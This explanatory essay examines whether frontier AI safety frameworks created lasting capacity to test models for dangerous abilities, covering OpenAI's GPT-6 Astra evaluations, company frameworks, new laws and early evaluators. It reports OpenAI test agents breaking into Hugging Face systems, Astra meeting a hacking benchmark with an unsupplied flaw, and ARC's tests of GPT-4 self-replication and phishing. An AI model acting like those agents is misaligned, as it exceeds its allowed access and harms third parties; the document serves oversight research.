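# Did frontier AI safety frameworks build a lasting capacity to test for dangerous capabilities?

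## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A frontier AI safety framework sets out what a developer of highly capable AI models will do if those models become dangerous. The company names abilities that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It commits to testing its models for these abilities and specifies protections for particular levels of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The dangers that appear most often in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

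Frameworks began as voluntary promises that companies can rewrite. Their defenders argue that the frameworks have still created a more durable working capacity, spread across companies, independent organisations and governments, to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Judging that claim means asking what would have happened if no company had adopted a framework.

### From test result to safeguard

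OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how the parts of a safety framework fit together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains two capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

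OpenAI first announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, based on tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI described further tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a system card being the report a developer publishes with a model. Its experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it no hints, and only supervised for safety and checked results. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also compromised the operating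 system within 12 hours.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that the threshold had been crossed. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with more training to refuse harmful requests and with monitors that can halt a task midway. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, because it could not yet rule out that the model needed them. It said it might relax the protections if further tests came out well. Under rules like these, a good test is useful to the company as well as to the public, because only a convincing result can show that an expensive safeguard is unnecessary.

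The Astra case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a framework caused a company's behaviour. Shortly before the August announcement, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response. That summer's new security was therefore partly a response to an accident and partly a response to a threshold, and a company with no framework might well have reacted to the accident too.

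### What a test involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It needs a task, a serious effort to get the model's best performance, a scoring method, and usually human results for comparison.

TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, is fairly typical. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they altered several steps so that a model could not just recall the answer. The scientists wrote three questions for each of 52 procedures. Each question contains a mistake and a description of the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong. OpenAI chose this task because it suspects that hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main things a novice lacks when trying to make a known biological weapon. The test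 is informative only to the extent that this hypothesis is right.

Twelve other PhD experts took the same test. OpenAI set its warning line at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.44%. With twelve people in the comparison group, that line depends on how the best two or three happened to score.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. If testers do too little of it, a dangerous model can look safe. Elicitation depends partly on how much computation the model is allowed to use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran several models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the models kept getting further as the institute raised their limit towards 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI therefore treats its own scores as a lower bound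 on what Astra can do.

Refusals can also distort test scores. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a declined question is normally marked wrong. On a 60-question test of obscure laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI used as its expert baseline. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, so whether Astra beat the baseline depended on how refusals were scored. OpenAI can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, as it did for its Critical-level biology tests.

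No single score shows whether Astra has dangerous capabilities. It scored above the warning line on three of four laboratory tests. On the fourth, it scored 45.37% even with refusals counted as successes, below the 54% that marked the 80th percentile of 19 scientists. OpenAI applied High safeguards as a precaution, but said that studies of people doing real laboratory work might change the conclusion.

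Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three laboratory tests that Astra passed because it suspects saturation, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. ExploitBench, a public hacking test, had a different problem. Astra got a perfect score, but in one task it could not exploit the flaw the testers had supplied, so it used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new set of tasks from flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Anyone who wants to keep testing models has to keep doing this kind of work, which is one reason to speak of a capacity to test rather than a stock of tests.

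### Who does the testing

The developer's staff ran most of the tests reported in Astra's system card. They can access the model before anyone else, and they are closest to the people who decide on release.

Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer and of government. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. For Astra, OpenAI brought in SecureBio to test biology and the security company Irregular to test hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. These results may well be compatible, because the tests used different targets and OpenAI gave the model source code, days of running time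 and up to 64 helper agents. Still, Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for calling Astra Critical, since that threshold concerns hardened systems.

Government institutes are the remaining layer. AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI had Astra attack a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Astra took over the network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. It published the results on 1 December, three months after the public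 release.

### What the advocates expected in 2023

The claim that frameworks would build a lasting capacity to test for dangerous capabilities is as old as the frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, made it in its September 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The post describes a policy with five components: limits on dangerous abilities, the protections needed below those limits, procedures for testing, a planned response up to a pause in development, and a way for outsiders to check that the company follows the policy.

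The main promised benefit was that a company would pause if tests found danger and its protections were not ready. Testing capacity was a further benefit. METR reasoned that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, while the companies learned by running tests and sorting out the practical difficulties. The voluntary policies would be a "testbed" that eventually produced field-tested policies. The practices would then be valuable to anyone writing standards or laws, and regulators would find "people to hire" among the staff who had carried them out.

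Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the idea, argued along similar lines in October 2023. He expected frameworks to build procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation would need, and to make effective regulation more likely. He would have had serious reservations if he had thought frameworks would make such regulation harder. He also thought the tests in Anthropic's first policy were very rough, and wanted better ones with a clearer connection to risk.

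Neither METR nor Christiano thought voluntary policies would be enough. METR edited its post that October after readers worried that it presented such policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR said it was "realistic to hope" that the capacity argument would hold, but warned that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was so new that reliable warning signs might not be achievable. METR also had an interest in the forecast, because it was advising several parties on such policies and more frameworks would mean more demand for its kind of work. The forecast could still be right, but it needs support from other sources.

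The pause and the testing capacity are separate benefits, so one can fail while the other succeeds. For example, a company might drop its promise to pause but keep all its testers.

### What counts as capacity, and as lasting

"Capacity" covers several things that can come apart, and it helps to take them separately.

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires people, methods, access and money. It needs virologists who can write questions whose answers models cannot look up, and security researchers who can tell an attack that works on a real browser from one that works only on a weakened copy. Methods become outdated as models improve. Access matters because an outsider with only the public version of Astra would mostly have measured its refusals. SecureBio received a version without the biological safeguards, and some companies have gone further by letting an evaluator work inside the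 firm with access close to an employee's. Money pays for the experts, computing and equipment.

The last part is influence on decisions. An institute could lack this even with full access, just as it could lack access even with superb staff. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders decide. If nobody with authority has to read a test's results, the test still makes a useful addition to public knowledge, but it doesn't directly protect anyone.

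"Lasting" also needs a testable definition. Here it means that the capacity survives three kinds of shock: a company weakens its framework, a government changes, or a major funder leaves. The first has already happened. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but on 24 February 2026 it published a substantially different version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Law may soften such shocks, because a legal duty to test would remain after a company had lost interest in its own policy. GovAI describes frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

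### Which way the cause might run

If frameworks created the capacity, testing teams, budgets and access agreements should appear mostly after companies adopted frameworks, and companies without a framework should have few of them. Teams should shrink when a company loosens its framework. People who worked at these companies should remember thresholds as the reason for hiring, so testimony such as the 2026 retrospective by Holden Karnofsky, another early advocate, is relevant.

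A more modest possibility is that companies would have developed the capacity anyway, and frameworks enlarged or steered it. Models were becoming visibly more dangerous, governments were worried, and no company wants its product to help cause a catastrophe. If this explanation is right, some testing should predate the frameworks, and companies without a framework should still test, but less thoroughly or for different dangers. The key evidence would be a change in the pace or direction of testing after a company adopted a framework, such as moving staff to test the abilities for which it had just written thresholds. Cutting back a framework should then slow testing or make it less focused, but not end it.

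Evaluators may instead have created the frameworks. METR's 2023 post is some evidence for this, since ARC Evals was an evaluator before the first framework appeared and METR says it introduced the concept. Evidence that evaluators already had their own staff, methods and funding, and that companies copied their drafts, would strengthen the case. It would also weaken any argument that credits the frameworks with the evaluators' existence.

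These accounts can each be partly true. An evaluator may write the template for a policy, and the policy may then oblige companies to open their models to evaluators, who grow as a result. The five parts of capacity may also have different origins. The methods could have come from evaluators, the access from company commitments, and the money from philanthropists or governments who would have paid regardless. These accounts will be hard to separate with simple before-and-after comparisons, especially because AISI began testing models within about two months of the first framework.

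## What the framework documents and related laws require

The wording of the frameworks is some evidence of how much testing capacity they could have created. A company that promises to test every new model before release has more reason to keep testers on its staff than one that promises to test "where appropriate". But companies can break their promises or do more than they promised.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish a framework. Four more signed later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had published theirs before the summit, and the other nine came afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published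 one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### Promises about testing

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe some form of accountability, nine set out when or how often the company will test, and seven cover elicitation. The frameworks from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI cover neither test timing nor elicitation. These counts include any framework that covers the subject, though the commitments vary a great deal.

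OpenAI makes one of the firmer promises about when it will test. Before deployment, it runs a set of automated tests on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework, including every frontier model it plans to release and any internal-only agent that is a substantial advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The company will reassess a later version only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company believes that this could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. A footnote also lets the company skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. According to the wording METR quotes, Meta runs initial tests on an early version of a model and investigates further if the model performs well enough.

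Only a few companies commit to testing on a regular schedule. Microsoft promises a preliminary check at least every six months. Naver aims for one every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new check after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions since then. A regular schedule probably does more to maintain testing capacity than a promise to test before launch, because the company needs testers between launches too.

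The difference between strong and weak wording matters most for elicitation. OpenAI aims to find everything that a realistic attacker could get out of the model. It promises to test a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Google DeepMind will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding" and extra computation to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. Both companies could end up testing in the same way, but it would be much harder to show that Google DeepMind had fallen short of its commitment.

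xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has the most precise numbers of the four companies and some of the weakest testing commitments. xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". It will release a model if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Both criteria measure how a model behaves. A model that knew exactly how to make a biological weapon could pass the first one by refusing to explain. xAI does mention separate tests of dangerous abilities, but these release criteria don't depend on them.

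### Promises about people and outsiders

None of METR's nine elements concerns the number of testers or their budget. Companies tend to describe who is responsible but not what resources those people will have. Anthropic came closest in the version that Stelling and colleagues examined, which made a named officer responsible for the "allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy. Google DeepMind's single paragraph on internal governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" but names no team or post. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reasonably calls this section thin.

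Commitments to outside testing are even weaker. Google DeepMind says it "may engage" outside parties, including governments, "where appropriate". Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate". In its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, OpenAI says it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model only if it decides that the model warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed more firmly that it "will solicit input from external experts", but it could do that without letting anyone test the model.

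A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has weaker wording. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how it meets its legal obligations. In it, the company says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which could include independent evaluators.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, check its conclusions with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. Members find outside assessments most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified.

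For the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI sought confirmation by asking outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it leaves OpenAI as the only party that has run the experiment.

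The third use, supplying expertise, affects capacity differently. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it saves developers from keeping large permanent teams for every possible risk. A company might therefore use outside evaluators more and employ fewer specialists itself, so total capacity need not grow. The Forum also says that outside assessments "do not replace" internal work, that few organisations can do them rigorously and securely, and that sustainable funding is an unsolved problem. If qualified evaluators are that scarce, "when available" partly reflects a real shortage, but companies can help to reduce it because they are the evaluators' potential customers.

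### How strong the promises are

In a study done at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

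Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The overall percentages are hard to interpret. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and a new industry is likely to do badly against standards that other industries developed over decades. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's scores predate the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

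On individual criteria, no company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its test protocols. An outsider who only reruns a company's tests may never get to ask whether they are the right tests. For example, an outside biologist might want to challenge OpenAI's assumption that troubleshooting laboratory procedures is a main obstacle for novices. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for having third parties replicate their tests. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

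METR's count of nine companies is weak evidence of regular testing, because a company can describe when it tests without committing to a particular frequency. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule.

### What the law now requires

Three legal regimes now refer to frontier AI safety frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All three acts are binding, and companies can choose to sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

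| | Published framework? | Testing? | Outside evaluators? | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | As set out in the company's own framework | No, but the company must disclose their involvement | Since 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Yes | As set out in the company's own framework | No | From 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office |
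| EU AI Act and Code | Framework goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary | Yes | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" a list of subjects, including capability thresholds and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law seems to allow a company to report that they were not involved at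 all. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies that spend billions on computing, so the embarrassment of a public case might matter more.

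New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish a framework. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The act had not taken effect at the start of December 2026.

The European rules require the most. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Under the Code, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must also use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Code also covers the resources for testing. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document that draws on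 the Code, has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate evaluation resources and independent external assessors. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

The US Congress has not imposed a comparable duty. Opponents in the Senate blocked a federal bill on mandatory safety reviews on 29 September 2026. The bill might have required US companies to undergo review regardless of what they chose to write in their frameworks.

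### Whether frameworks became lasting by becoming law

One argument for the frameworks is that legislators have made them compulsory, so it no longer matters much if companies lose interest in them. This argument clearly has some merit. In its document for regulators, OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. The EU Code calls on signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, which is very similar to how the companies' thresholds work.

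The American laws mostly require companies to have a framework but let them decide what it contains, so a company can meet the requirement without committing to maintain its testing capacity. It could cut its testing team in half, or stop using outside evaluators, and still comply with SB 53 if it had never promised otherwise in its framework.

Making frameworks legally binding may even encourage vaguer promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". OpenAI has separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under SB 53, OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025,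 which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than Anthropic's main policy.

OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rewrite could make the rules stronger or weaker. If it weakened the conditional promise to work with outside evaluators, OpenAI would not need to change its official framework under SB 53, which says only that OpenAI "may" consult them. OpenAI can also change the official framework. It undertakes to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days, which would inform the public of a weaker commitment but not prevent it.

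The American laws probably still support some testing indirectly. A company has to explain how it assesses its thresholds and then report results for each new frontier model, which would be difficult without staff to run tests. These requirements should preserve a minimum of internal testing capacity at the largest developers. They do much less for outside evaluators, who need income and access to models, which SB 53 does not guarantee.

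The argument is strongest in the EU, because the Code calls for qualified people, adequate resources and outside evaluation. OpenAI's use of "may" is also weaker evidence there, since its published document is only a summary of a fuller framework for EU purposes. It is less clear that company frameworks led to these requirements. EU negotiators agreed on the duty to evaluate the most capable models in December 2023, when Anthropic's policy was three months old and OpenAI was just publishing its own. The duty would probably exist without them. The frameworks' influence is easier to see in details of the Code that were drafted later, such as its capability tiers.

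### Where the texts stop being useful

All of this evidence concerns what companies have written, and their conduct can be worse or better. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

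OpenAI did more outside testing of Astra than its framework requires. Its official framework under SB 53 says only that it may consult outsiders, but it brought in SecureBio and Irregular to test the model. Company rankings also change when researchers look beyond the documents. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also judged companies on their wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

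Staffing is especially hard to judge from the documents. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Frontier Governance Framework mentions a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the document, but it does not commit OpenAI to a testing team of any size.

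## Which evaluators existed before the first framework

OpenAI and a group of outside experts were testing GPT-4 for dangerous abilities in the year before Anthropic adopted the first safety framework. A framework cannot have created an organisation that was already at work, although it may have helped that organisation grow or changed what it tested. These are the main events from 2022 to the Seoul summit:

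| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funds the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside experts to test it |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy recommends another $1.25 million for ARC; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Researchers hold a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations |
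| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and describes ARC's tests of it; Anthropic releases Claude |
| 17 March 2023 | ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, reports on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| April 2023 | The UK government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| May 2023 | Researchers publish *Model evaluation for extreme risks*; Apollo Research launches on 29 May |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy recommends $1.5 million for Apollo |
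| July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments by AI companies on 21 July; Anthropic publishes its red-teaming of "frontier threats" |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general proposal for such policies |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces its Preparedness team |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the Bletchley summit and turns its taskforce into AISI |
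| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |

### What the first tests consisted of

More than 50 outside experts worked on GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, but also economics, law and education, so only some of them did what would now count as dangerous-capability evaluation.

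The security experts found that GPT-4 could explain a flaw in a short piece of code but was bad at turning flaws into working attacks. The weapons experts found that it sometimes saved them several hours of research, though its answers were often too vague to use. A chemistry tester linked GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a supplier's catalogue. GPT-4 used these tools to find compounds for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous chemicals.

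OpenAI's automated tests at the time covered topics such as hate speech, self-harm and illicit advice. For the most serious risks, it seems to have relied mainly on the people it brought in.

The evaluation team at ARC, the research nonprofit where Paul Christiano worked, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. The team, which later became METR, put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, with a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

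The team improvised much of this testing. Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed its written instructions. Staff sometimes picked the best of several outputs, or corrected an invented fact to see whether GPT-4 could then finish the task. They did this partly because they could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks.

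ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but OpenAI called the assessment preliminary. ARC had tested only earlier versions of the model, and the final version could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgement. It published this on 14 March 2023, the same day it released GPT-4 without that testing. OpenAI had no published framework at the time that might have made it wait.

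ARC Evals later tested the released version of GPT-4. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave twelve tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The easiest tasks were about as hard as searching Wikipedia. According to the team's post *ARC Evals new report*, the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, so access to the final model affected the results.

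The team called this work a pilot study, and its report has thirteen authors. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how one outsider wrote a new agent and reproduced some of the results, which suggests that the original study was small in scale.

### Evaluators elsewhere

Google DeepMind was also running tests before it had a framework. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described the company's projects on manipulation, including a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. The paper appeared in May 2023, a year before the framework.

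"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a paper co-written by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, listed nine dangerous capabilities, from hacking to building new AI systems. It said that very few existing tests were aimed at extreme risks and described the supply of outside auditors as "under-developed".

By July 2023, Anthropic was testing for biological weapons risks through red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Drawing on this work, it judged that Claude 2 sometimes gave weapons information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk.

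Apollo Research launched in London to detect deception, which it defined as a model appearing to share its developers' aims while hiding that it does not. Apollo Research (2023) intended to become an outside auditor of the most advanced models, but at first it was more a plan than a working evaluator. Its longer launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research*, reported a $1.4 million funding gap for the first year and said Apollo still hoped to set up pilot projects with AI companies. During that first year, Apollo did test OpenAI's fine-tuning service before OpenAI launched it.

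The British government's decision to build its own expertise also came before the first framework, though most of its testing came later. The taskforce dates from April 2023, but AISI began building its testing team in November, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Within about a year, it had published results for four language models and tested several others before release.

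Before September 2023, there were at least two outside evaluators and a government taskforce, and companies did some testing internally. These efforts were all small, and ARC Evals is the only independent organisation known to have tested leading models for dangerous capabilities before their release.

METR's published evaluations did not become more frequent soon after the first framework, as they should have if frameworks had quickly opened companies' models to outsiders. METR lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and then nothing until a report on GPT-4o in August 2024, by which time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks. The list leaves out unpublished work and advice to companies, so METR may have done more than the list shows. Still, any effect on published outside testing was slow, and the many reports METR has published since August 2024 could have causes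 other than the frameworks.

### How evaluators shaped the first frameworks

Anthropic attributed the idea of a framework to ARC Evals, even though ARC Evals's general proposal came out a week after Anthropic's first policy. In that policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach.

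ARC Evals influenced the tests as well as the general idea. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to succeed half the time on a set of tasks that would show early signs of self-replication. Anthropic developed these evaluations in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, which had first tested for this ability with a person acting as the browser.

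The policy seems to have affected testing for biological risks. Anthropic wrote that it was working with outside experts on tests of bioweapons risk "to meet ASL-3 commitments", and that these would be a more systematic version of its recent red-teaming. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to take substantial effort and investment. This is the best evidence in the 2023 documents that a framework increased evaluation capacity. Anthropic was already testing in July, and by September it had a formal reason to test regularly. But Anthropic was describing plans, and it might have made the tests more systematic anyway as its models improved.

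Frameworks may also have influenced government testing. After the Seoul summit, AISI began to identify its own capability thresholds. It wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. This is very close to how company frameworks work, and AISI adopted it after building a team.

### Whether plans for frameworks came first

One objection to this reading is that frameworks may have had effects before any were published. People were working on them long before September 2023, and if companies and funders expected such policies, they might have supported evaluators in preparation.

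There is good evidence that the planning started early. In her June 2023 interview, Barnes spoke of ARC Evals trying to "draft the standards". The threshold she already had in mind was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no one tried to stop it. She thought companies should scale up models more capable than GPT-4 only after careful tests, or with some other convincing argument that they were safe. ARC Evals said on an old version of its website that it might one day certify companies under "voluntary safety standards we propose". In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues urged developers to write internal policies for responding to test results, and suggested that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause training.

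The objection is fairly strong for ARC Evals, which developed its tests and policy ideas together and may have regarded the tests as preparation for standards from the beginning. In that case, asking which came first is somewhat artificial. But ARC Evals gained access to GPT-4 before any company had adopted a framework. OpenAI said it granted the access to assess the risk that a model might seek power, and its system card does not mention a planned framework.

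The objection is much weaker for Apollo. Apollo's launch announcement mentions auditing AI companies and helping to draft regulations, but not company policies with capability thresholds. In the comments on the longer post, a reader asked what should happen after a dangerous-capability evaluation "goes off", and someone replied, agreeing that people had neglected this question. Frameworks are meant to answer it. If it still seemed unanswered in mid-2023, Apollo is unlikely to have been founded mainly in expectation of frameworks.

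The objection is also weaker than it may seem, because ARC Evals could have drafted standards even if no company had adopted a framework, and might have offered them to governments instead. But no company would have been bound by its own policy to act on the test results.

### Other causes on the timeline

OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so that release does not explain why early testing began. The public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 could more easily explain why governments became involved in 2023, and perhaps why several companies were willing to make public promises that summer.

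Philanthropic money better explains why the outside evaluators existed. According to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, Open Philanthropy had recommended $265,000 for ARC before the November 2022 grant, which was to cover two years. Both grants were for general support, and Open Philanthropy described ARC's work as research on aligning AI with human interests. The money helped sustain the organisation from which ARC Evals grew, but the grant records don't show how much of it paid for testing.

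The case is clearer for Apollo, which described itself at its launch as "heavily bottlenecked by funding". The following month, three months before the first framework, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs, slightly more than the first-year funding gap Apollo had reported. Open Philanthropy is a donor interested in the risks of AI, and its grant description, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, mentions research on whether models are safe or deceptive but not company policies.

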